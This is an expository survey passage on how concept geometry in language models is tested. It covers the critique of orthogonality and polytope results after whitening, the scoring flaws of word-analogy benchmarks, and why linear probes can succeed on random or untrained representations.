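Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal, the way "queen" differs from "king" only in gender. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the framework to features such as "is an animal". It required that adding the animal vector to a context make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird.

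It follows that every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector. Otherwise, adding the vector would favour some animals over others. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. This gives the vector ℓ(animal) a length as well as a direction, which makes it possible to subtract one feature from another. Park and colleagues proved that, under the causal inner product,

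ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

The step from animal to mammal is orthogonal to the animal vector, which distinguishes animals from everything else. By the same reasoning, the step from mammal to bird is orthogonal to the animal vector and to the step from plant to animal.

A category with several values becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces and one corner for each value. Mammal, bird, reptile and fish, for example, form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. In Gemma and LLaMA-3, they found the right angles and polytopes that the theory predicts.

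### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained model

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* (2024), Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry. They plotted words for joy in the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general. The plot had the same right-angled pattern as the one for animals, although joy and sadness might be expected to point in opposite directions. They then made up five categories of about 100 unrelated things each, and these also produced right angles and neat polytopes. Animal categories still produced them when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

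Park, who was first author on both criticized papers, replied that the emotion plot did not test joy against sadness, because the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. Park estimated one from their word lists and found that its cosine with sadness was 0.22, so the two are neither opposite nor orthogonal. A small positive cosine makes sense if both vectors contain a component common to all emotion words. The results for nonsense categories and untrained vectors do not depend on this mistake, and Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines.

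### What whitening does to angles

Take k words with vectors in n dimensions, subtract the mean and whiten them to get z₁, …, z_k. By construction,

(1/k) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. The critics took this to mean that the words become orthogonal to one another. In fact it concerns the coordinates, not pairs of words. The four whitened film reviews in the first section meet this condition at (±1, ±1), yet the reviews at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) point in opposite directions.

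The critics' conclusion is still nearly right. Suppose first that there are at most n + 1 words, and that their centred vectors have no linear relation except that they sum to zero. If Z is the matrix with the whitened vectors as its rows, then ZᵀZ is k times the identity on the k − 1 dimensions that the words span. This forces ZZᵀ, the table of all dot products between words, to have k − 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Every pair of words then has the same cosine:

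cosine(zᵢ, zⱼ) = −1/(k − 1).

For example, whitening turns three words at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1) into an equilateral triangle with cosines of −0.5, and it does the same to any other three words that do not lie on a line. With 1,001 words in at least 1,000 dimensions, every cosine is −0.001, so the whitened angles contain no information about the words' original positions.

Real vocabularies have many more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the angles equal. It does fix their average size. Adding up the squared dot products over all pairs, including each word with itself, gives

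Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢ·zⱼ)² = k²n,

and the average squared length of the vectors is n. If the whitened vectors all have the same length, the average squared cosine between different words is therefore

(k − n) / (n(k − 1)),

which is about 1/n when k is much larger than n. No arrangement of k vectors in n dimensions has a lower average. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so a typical cosine is about 1/√2048, or 0.022, which corresponds to an angle of 88.7 degrees. When the lengths differ, the average is still 1/n if each pair counts in proportion to the product of its squared lengths and each word's pairing with itself is included.

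This calculation doesn't use the meaning of the word vectors, so the average is the same for a trained model and an untrained one. To learn anything about the model, we have to look at which pairs have cosines well above 0.022 and whether those pairs are related in meaning. Park's cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness is about ten times the typical value, so it probably reflects something the model learned.

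Vectors can be nearly orthogonal without whitening. If we draw two vectors in n dimensions independently, with every direction equally likely, their cosine has mean zero and variance 1/n. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine's typical size is again 0.022. An untrained unembedding matrix is close to this case. In a trained model whose vectors share a few dominant directions, whitening removes that shared pattern and brings the angles back towards those of random vectors.

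### Why nonsense forms neat shapes

Explaining the hierarchy result requires both near-orthogonality between words and the fact that every mammal word is an animal word. Near-orthogonality alone is not enough, because if ℓ(mammal) and ℓ(animal) were orthogonal, ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) could not be orthogonal to ℓ(animal).

Take six unrelated words whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Call any three of them a category, and call one of those three its subcategory. If the average of its words represents each, the vectors are

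category = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
subcategory = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The dot product of the category with the subcategory minus the category is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the theorem requires. The same holds for any category and any subset of it. The critics gave a similar example but used sums instead of averages, which makes the dot product 1 − 3 = −2. Averages are the right choice because they satisfy Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a feature vector. The estimator Park and colleagues actually use is a form of linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for how the words in a category vary, but averages are enough to show the effect.

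The same overlap makes nonsense categories look like well-formed polytopes. Suppose each category vector is the average of 100 nearly orthogonal word vectors of length L. The average has length L/√100, or 0.1L. If we project the 100 words onto the category vectors, they land around the tip of their own category's vector, because each word contributed to it. In 2,048 dimensions, they scatter around the tip by about 0.022L in each direction, so the clusters are easy to see even though the words have nothing in common. A new word from the same nonsense category would land near the origin.

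The polytopes being solid and containing no other concepts also means little, because random vectors would almost always give the same result. Four vectors form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a single plane, which four random vectors in a high-dimensional space practically never do. A random vector p lies inside a polytope only if it is a weighted average of the corners, so the weighted average of the corners' projections onto p would have to equal p's full length. If all the vectors have the same length, each projection is typically only about 2% of that length, and even the largest among a million random corners would be only about 12%.

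### What survives the critique

The theorem that unifies a concept's two directions is a conditional result that does not depend on any of these plots. If concepts have consistent unembedding directions and an inner product makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal, then that inner product maps each concept's direction for reading to its direction for steering. Random vectors that pass the orthogonality test do not refute the theorem, but they show that passing the test is weak evidence that its conditions hold.

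Park and colleagues also tested the steering directions. They multiplied LLaMA-2's gender direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added the result to the final activation for "Long live the". As they increased the strength, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and eventually the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". In similar contexts, the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same, so the direction did not affect capitalisation.

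The capitalisation experiment only measures orthogonality again in another form. At the last layer, the change in the log-odds of "King" over "king" is exactly the steering strength times the causal inner product of the gender direction with γ(King) − γ(king). A random direction would also have left capitalisation nearly unchanged. Steering does not require the causal inner product either, because Nguyen and Leng built directions from differences between activations that moved gender and capitalisation as intended in the same model and contexts.

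*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger support for whitening. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each input from a few of them. Muchane and colleagues trained one on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2-2B, after dropping about 70,000 rare or meaningless entries from the model's vocabulary. With whitening, the autoencoder rebuilt "Queen" from features for words about kings, words about women and words starting with "qu". Without whitening, the features seemed to have no coherent meaning.

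Near-orthogonality cannot explain this, because an autoencoder trained on random vectors would not be expected to group "Queen" with other words for women. However, Muchane and colleagues judged the features by reading examples, and two of the four researchers had helped develop the causal inner product. They also compared whitening only with no whitening, so a simpler correction, such as rescaling each coordinate, might have worked just as well. For activations from inside the model, they used ordinary Euclidean distance and still found interpretable features. The study therefore supports whitening Gemma's unembedding vectors, but it does not support treating the causal inner product as the one correct geometry.

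### Random parents, shuffled words and split data

Park and colleagues added baselines to a revised version of the hierarchy paper, and Park described them in the reply to the critics. One baseline replaced each concept's true parent with a random one. The cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was then no longer zero, and Park concluded that high dimension alone does not explain the original result.

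That conclusion is correct, but it does not show that the geometry reflects meaning. Lee and colleagues argue that the comparison is close to trivial. A random parent r is almost orthogonal to the mammal vector m, so

r · (m − r) ≈ −r · r,

which is negative for any vector r except zero. The comparison would come out this way even if the true parent had nothing in common with its child except shared words.

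A second baseline confirmed that shared words matter. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that a child might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent would contain those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained, as expected from the six-word example.

They then split the words used to estimate the vectors, so that a child category's words were no longer a subset of its parent's. The orthogonality disappeared with shuffled vectors but remained with the original ones. The table gives the cosines expected from random vectors if each category is represented by the average of its word vectors, and all word vectors are orthogonal and equally long.

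| Words used for the child and the parent | Cosine between the parent and the child minus the parent |
|---|---|
| 25 for the child, all among the parent's 100 | 0 |
| 25 for the child and 100 others for the parent | −0.45 |
| 100 for the child and 100 others for the parent | −0.71 |

The split test is the best evidence in this dispute that the hierarchy result reflects something the model learned. The cosine can stay near zero without shared words only if mammal words project, by about the right amount, onto an animal vector estimated from other words. Random vectors have no such common component. The test does not show that whitening is necessary to find this component. Showing that would require running the same split with the Euclidean inner product.

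Likewise, near-orthogonality between separable concepts, such as a cosine of 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions, is no evidence of a special relation, because nonsense categories would give the same value. It would be informative if separable concepts had cosines clearly closer to zero than random categories with the same word counts and overlaps, or if related concepts had clearly larger ones, as capitalisation and the language pairs appear to.

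Hierarchical structure may also exist without exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that, among related words, the directions of greatest variance separate broad branches of WordNet and directions of smaller variance separate finer ones, in both word2vec and large language models. Whitening those words would equalise the variances and erase this order.

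*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to multi-word names, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", and to layers before the last. It distinguishes finding and steering a parent concept from the harder test of whether editing one concept has the right effects on the rest of the hierarchy. Unlike an edit at the last layer, an edit at an earlier layer passes through the model's nonlinear steps, so the inner product alone does not determine its effect.

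## Did the word analogies that began the subject depend on how they were scored?

Much of the early evidence for linear structure came from an analogy test. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, wrote the king–queen analogy as king − man + woman ≈ queen. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced models designed to maximize accuracy on this arithmetic. Its test, now known as the Google set, has 19,544 questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?"

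Call the example pair a and a* (man, woman), the start word b (king) and the correct answer b* (queen). The usual rule picks

the word x with the highest cos(x, b − a + a*), where x is not a, a* or b.

Excluding the input words turned out to matter a great deal, although *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) mentions it only in brackets: "we discard the input words from the search".

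### A right answer from a wrong offset

Suppose five words have these vectors:

king = (10, 0), queen = (10, 2), castle = (8, −6), man = (2, 9), woman = (2, 8)

The step from man to woman is (0, −1), and the step from king to queen is (0, 2). The two steps point in opposite directions, so these vectors have no consistent gender offset. The test computes king − man + woman = (10, −1) and compares it with every word.

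| Word | Cosine with (10, −1) |
|---|---|
| king | 0.995 |
| queen | 0.956 |
| castle | 0.856 |
| woman | 0.145 |
| man | 0.119 |

The nearest word is "king", but the rule excludes it, so the next nearest word, "queen", counts as correct. This result shows only that "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found the same pattern in real vectors from word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it in text. Without the exclusion, the nearest word was the start word b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

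Linzen then tried baselines that ignore some or all of the offset. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the singular noun was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Across all 14 relations, the full method averaged 60% and the nearest-neighbour baseline about 24%, so the offset contributed to the score, but far less than the 60% alone suggests.

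When Linzen reversed the analogy questions, accuracy on well-known capitals fell from 90% to 53%. If the test measures offsets, reversing the questions should make no difference, because the offset is the same in both directions. Across relations, changes in accuracy closely followed changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline.

*The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) repeated the comparison with GloVe, another method of learning word vectors. Allowing the input words as answers cut accuracy on the Google set from 71.9% to 19.4% for 300-dimensional vectors and from 46.2% to 30.4% for 50-dimensional vectors. Which vectors scored higher therefore depended on whether the input words were excluded.

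### Why the start word wins

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that the offset is usually too short to move the start word anywhere else, as in the example above. They also showed that success depends heavily on how close b is to the right answer, b*. In GloVe, accuracy was 1.3% when the cosine between them was below 0.1 and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9.

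Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, dispute the part about length. In their word2vec vectors the offsets were about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is that the offsets are not similar enough to one another. If every word vector has length 1, their algebra implies that the correct answer beats the start word only when

(a* − a) · (b* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b*).

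Suppose both pairs have the same internal cosine s. Each offset then has a squared length of 2(1 − s), so the left-hand side is 2(1 − s) times the cosine between the offsets. Dividing both sides by 2(1 − s) leaves a simple condition:

cosine between the offsets > 0.5.

The length cancels out. Grammatical inflections were the most regular type of relation that Fournier and colleagues tested, but in word2vec the average cosine between their offsets was only about 0.3, so the start word usually ranks first.

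A long offset can also leave the order of the remaining words almost unchanged. If the offset is perpendicular to "king" and to the candidate answers, adding it to "king" lowers every candidate's cosine by the same factor. The candidate nearest to "king" therefore still ranks first once the rule excludes "king" itself.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already shown that the rule needs no notion of an offset at all. For vectors of length 1, it picks the word with the highest value of

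cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

The analogy score is a sum of three word similarities, so one large term can outweigh the other two. In one test with word2vec vectors, the analogy was "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", and "Mosul", an Iraqi city, scored higher than "Iraq". Mosul's cosine with Baghdad was 0.755, while Iraq's was 0.631. The other two terms raised Iraq's score relative to Mosul's by only about 0.03 in total.

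They also tried scoring by direction alone, choosing the word whose offset from b had the highest cosine with a* − a. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. But a vocabulary of 190,000 words contains many that lie in a feminine direction from "king" without being royal, so the drop is weaker evidence against consistent offsets than it looks. On a different test, which only involved ranking word pairs already known to be related, direction alone did better than the usual rule (44.8% against 38.5%).

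### From 80% to under 30% on a broader test

The Google set was also weighted towards relations that the method handles well. More than half of its questions about meaning, as opposed to grammar, concern countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader benchmark, BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. The relations are split evenly among inflection (strong, stronger), word formation (create, recreate), word meaning (sofa, couch) and knowledge of the world (Athens, Greece).

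Gladkova and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. The vectors did especially badly on word formation, where only three of the ten relations reached 20%. People often describe the result as a fall from 75% to under 30%, as Lee and colleagues do in their survey, but the 75% comes from the original GloVe paper. That comparison therefore mixes different vectors and slightly understates the fall.

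Rogers and colleagues give an example of how irregular the offsets can be. They asked for the word that relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire", then repeated the question with nine other pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". Only one of the ten pairs, "apply" and "reapply", produced "remarry". The others produced words such as "marries", "eloped" and "fiancée".

Vectors can score low on the analogy test even when they contain the relevant information. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) trained a logistic regression to recognise the kind of word wanted, such as verbs beginning with "re-", and multiplied its probability by each candidate's cosine with the start word. For word formation in word2vec, this raised accuracy from 11.2% to 45.6%, while averaging the offset over many example pairs raised it only to 15.2%. The analogy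 test had therefore missed some structure as well as giving the appearance of structure that wasn't there, although the classifier had found a class of words rather than a shared offset.

### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

The exclusion rule also shaped some of the best-known examples of bias in AI. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016) takes its title from one analogy and lists "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" among its examples of stereotypes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot retested such analogies with and without the rule in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), using the standard word2vec vectors.

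| Question | Answer with inputs barred | Answer with inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The usual rule excludes "doctor", so the vectors could not have produced the unbiased answer. But the answers in the last column don't prove that the vectors are unbiased either. When input words are allowed, the start word usually ranks first anyway (accuracy on the Google set fell from 74% to 21% when Nissim and colleagues allowed them), so "doctor" would probably come first even with heavily biased vectors.

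The 2016 paper also proposed a different formula, which compares directions but considers only pairs of words within a chosen maximum distance of each other. The formula's answer depends heavily on that maximum. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", with the paper's vocabulary of 50,000 words, Nissim and colleagues got "doctors" at a maximum distance of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9, "midwife" at 1.0 and "woman" at 1.2.

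Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a team that looked through the top few answers for evidence of racial bias and found it, then discovered that it had entered the question the wrong way round. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods have found, but they object to using analogies to measure them.

### Comparing true pairs with shuffled ones

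These criticisms left open whether the offsets were parallel, and Schluter gave a reason to doubt it. Word2vec and GloVe learn from the contexts in which words occur, which should put nationalities near one another and languages near one another. But this doesn't require "Dane" to have the same position relative to "Danish" as "Frenchman" has to "French". Swapping the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman" would break the analogy without changing the average similarity among nationalities.

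Fournier and colleagues turned this kind of swap into a measurement. They first noted that a high cosine between offsets is not enough to show that the offsets encode how individual words are paired. If France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, 0), the offsets from country to capital are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Wrongly pairing France with Beijing and China with Paris makes both offsets (10, 0) and raises the cosine to 1. The correct offsets are nearly parallel only because capitals lie in one region and countries in another, so their high cosine gives no information about which capital belongs to which country.

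Their pairing consistency score therefore compares true pairs with shuffled ones. They kept the first word of each pair and shuffled the second words within the relation, 50 times. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets. It is 0.5 if the pairing makes no difference and 1 if the true offsets are always more parallel. The table gives their results for word2vec on BATS.

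| Type of relation | Average cosine between true offsets | After shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Knowledge of the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Offsets for inflection were clearly more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, and so, more weakly, were offsets for word formation, despite its poor results on the analogy test. Offsets for knowledge of the world were more parallel than those for word formation, but shuffling removed only about a seventh of their average cosine, so most of it comes from the separation between categories. Offsets between words from mismatched relations of this type, which have no true pairing, had an even higher average cosine of 0.260. Offsets for word meaning were barely parallel, which is unsurprising for synonyms,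 since "sofa" and "couch" do not differ in any way that "car" and "automobile" would share.

These are averages over ten relations each, so a single relation may score much higher or lower. The results also depend on the vectors. Numberbatch, which is built from a general-knowledge database as well as text, scored 36% on the inflection questions in the usual test, against 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency for inflection was higher, at 0.924. GPT-2's input word vectors scored 0.65 for inflection and 0.73 for word formation, but 0.51 for the other two types.

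Even the best of these results, an average cosine of 0.295, corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, whereas word analogies are usually illustrated with parallel arrows. The angle would also change with the inner product. Schluter warns that such pictures are weak evidence. They usually show the two directions of greatest variance, and if the words form two separate clusters, lines drawn from one cluster to the other will look roughly parallel however the words are paired.

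### What replaced the test

Fournier and colleagues recommended replacing the analogy test with pairing consistency, and *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) calls the test "not a useful measure to begin with". Nissim and colleagues say that by 2019 researchers had already stopped using it on newer models such as BERT, which give a word a different vector in each context. The studies that Lee and colleagues survey mostly rely on linear probes, pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, and steering.

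The shuffled comparison is still useful for the second of these methods. Park and colleagues compared each concept's word pairs with random pairs, an easy baseline to beat. In word2vec, offsets between random words had an average cosine of zero, while offsets between wrongly paired words from the same relation had a positive average for every type of relation. A concept could therefore pass merely because its two groups of words occupy different regions. For grammatical concepts, the word2vec results suggest that the true pairing also matters. For pairs such as a country and its capital, only a shuffled comparison could show whether it does.

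## Why can a linear probe succeed on almost any high-dimensional representation?

Linear probes have largely replaced the analogy test, but they can also succeed too easily, for two main reasons. A probe with thousands of weights can fit any labels on a few hundred examples. The activations may also contain so many nonlinear functions of the input that some weighted sum of them matches the concept, even in a network with random weights. Testing the probe on new examples usually reveals the first problem but cannot reveal the second.

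### Five hundred prompts in 4,096 dimensions

In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. With two possible labels, N points have 2^N labellings. Suppose the points lie in d dimensions and any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. A flat boundary through the origin can then separate exactly

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

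of those labellings. A probe's constant b lets the boundary move away from the origin, which counts as one extra dimension.

The four film reviews in the first section have two numbers each, so d is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions both put the short favourable and long hostile reviews in one class and the remaining two in the other.

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable. This share equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. When N is no larger than d, there are too few tosses to exceed d − 1 heads, so every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, exactly half are. In high dimensions, the share falls sharply around N = 2d. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all labellings of 7,800 points are separable, compared with half for 8,192 points and fewer than 1 in 2,000 for 8,500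 points.

Many language models have activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Given 500 prompts, a linear probe can fit any of the 2^500 possible binary labellings, including random ones. Each prompt contributes one equation, w·h = label, where w is the probe's weights and h is the prompt's activation vector, and 500 independent equations in 4,096 unknowns always have a solution. For the same reason, a linear regression can reach an R-squared of 1 on its training data even when the targets are random numbers.

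The equations also have many solutions. We can add to w any vector whose dot product with each of the 500 activations is zero without changing any reading on the training data. These vectors form a 3,596-dimensional space. The training data therefore leave most of the probe's direction undetermined, and in practice the penalty on long weight vectors determines the rest.

Changing the inner product doesn't stop a linear probe from succeeding, because a linearly separable labelling stays separable under any invertible linear map. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that these maps also preserve a graded measure of separability, which counts the fewest points of one class that must fall on the same side of a linear boundary as all points of the other. Nonlinear steps such as ReLU can raise or lower that count.

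### Perfect on the training data, 72% on new data

Real activations are often linearly separable too. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, looked for a linear classifier with no training errors at 28 layers for each of six datasets, and found one in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat the count as a diagnostic because some fits did not converge, but those failures could only have made the count too low.

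The table compares these counts with the accuracy of their probe on held-out data, at the layer that did best in validation.

| Dataset | Layers with separable training data, out of 28 | Held-out accuracy across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Cities (statements about cities) | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| HateXplain (hateful posts) | 26 | 74.1–79.0% |
| Common (general claims) | 24 | 71.6–74.6% |

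Cities and HateXplain look equally linear when judged only on training data. On new data, the probe classifies almost all of Cities correctly but gets roughly a quarter of HateXplain wrong.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much a probe's direction changes when 20% of its data is left out. The typical cosine between directions from different runs was 0.90 when they tuned the penalty on large weights and 0.81 when they used a fixed penalty. These cosines should also be compared with a baseline, because two runs that each keep 80% of the examples have, on average, 80% of their examples in common. If the activations were nearly orthogonal and equally long, even random labels would give a cosine of about 0.8.

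### When memorising also works on new data

Held-out data can reveal memorisation only if the probe did not see the same items in training. Gao and colleagues checked this for CounterFact, a set of factual claims, by putting all the claims about a given subject in either the training set or the test set. At the best layer, their probe's accuracy averaged 85.8% with this split and 84.3% with an ordinary one, so there was no sign that it relied on memorised subjects.

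In language tasks, the same words usually appear in both the training and test halves of the data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this case. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using a set of 45 tags. They then gave each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

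| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the nonlinear probe did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Linear probes can memorise too, since they got 71.2% of the random tags right.

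The choice of score also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both real and random tags.

That explanation also reveals a weakness of the method, because control accuracy is meant to measure the probe alone but depends on the representation too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) otherwise found one probing method to be the most selective, but that method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective.

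The paper traces the contradiction to a hidden assumption that the representation cannot contain random labels. But if the activation identifies the word, a probe can look up any label that depends only on the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A simple rule takes far fewer bits than a memorised list of labels, so there is no need to tune the probe for selectivity.

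Newer controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a success above a failure. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position cannot explain that gap, though some other property of the text still could.

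### Random features that pass a held-out test

The second mechanism needs no memorising. After whitening, the four film reviews lie at (±1, ±1), with length as the first coordinate x and sentiment as the second coordinate y. No linear probe can separate the long favourable and short hostile reviews from the other two. Now pass each review through two ReLU units with arbitrary weights:

r₁ = ReLU(0.8x + 0.5y), r₂ = ReLU(−0.3x − 0.9y)

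| Review | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ + r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long favourable (1, 1) | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Short hostile (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Long hostile (1, −1) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Short favourable (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe on r₁ and r₂ with a threshold of 1.05 sorts all four reviews correctly. It also correctly sorts nearby new reviews, such as one at (0.9, 1.1), which scores 1.27. Nobody trained the two units to represent this grouping. Not every pair of units would work, but a hundred random units almost certainly would.

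This is a small case of a general result. If we compute enough random nonlinear features of an input, such as random weighted sums followed by ReLU, a linear combination of those features can approximate any continuous function of the input over a bounded range as closely as we like. In 2008 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that, for a suitably smooth class of functions, the error has two parts. One shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of features, and the other shrinks similarly with the number of training examples. A linear readout of random features can therefore learn a smooth target from a moderate amount of data and predict it well on new data.

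A train-test split cannot expose this, because both halves of the data pass through the same random features and the label depends on the input in the same way in both. The rule the probe learns on one half therefore holds on the other. The mistake is to conclude that the network represents the concept, when the probe built it from generic features.

A control with random labels would not reveal this either. If we shuffled the labels among many reviews near the four corners, a probe would get about 50% of new reviews right, compared with 100% for the real labels. Selectivity would therefore be 50 points, even though the network has learned nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". In a sense this representation does encode the property, as would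 almost any wide layer of random units.

The argument has limits, because the number of features needed can grow very quickly when the target is not smooth or depends on many inputs at once. We should therefore expect probes on untrained networks to do well on surface properties of the text, such as which words it contains, and badly on properties that require knowledge of the world.

### A dead salmon and a hundred random networks

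In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the main directions of variance in each layer with sentiment. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe beat chance. The paper notes that the correlations would no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests. The harder cases are probes that clearly beat chance but do no better than they would on a random network.

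To detect these, the researchers trained the same probe on the real network and on 100 randomised copies, then computed

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / 101.

| Property and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All layers far above | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All layers above | Only middle layers above |
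| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160m | All layers far above | Final layers clearly above |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. The test used 1,000 sentences, and the real network's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger test might detect it. The result is also weak evidence about other models. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 that passed a different kind of test, because adding it changed what the model wrote.

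For places, the researchers randomised only the layers above the word vectors. A linear probe on the trained word vectors reached an R-squared of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The comparison therefore measures only what the later layers add. Testing what the whole network learned would require randomising the word vectors too. A later section uses word vectors as a baseline for maps of place and time.

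An untrained network is the right comparison for the random-features problem, but it can understate what training changed. Random layers often preserve information about their input well, so probe accuracy may have little room to improve. Training could still gather that information into a single direction that the model uses, while barely changing probe accuracy.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

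The paper calls comparison with random networks "a low bar". Its larger proposal is to treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They would then report the lowest error they reached, its uncertainty, and whether other explanations fit equally well.

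For a linear probe, the allowed explanations are linear maps and the error is the share of wrong answers. Lee and colleagues define a linear representation by comparing the lowest possible error with a tolerance. Whether other linear maps fit equally well matters just as much. When many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, as with the 500 prompts, reporting one of them as "the" concept direction hides the rest.

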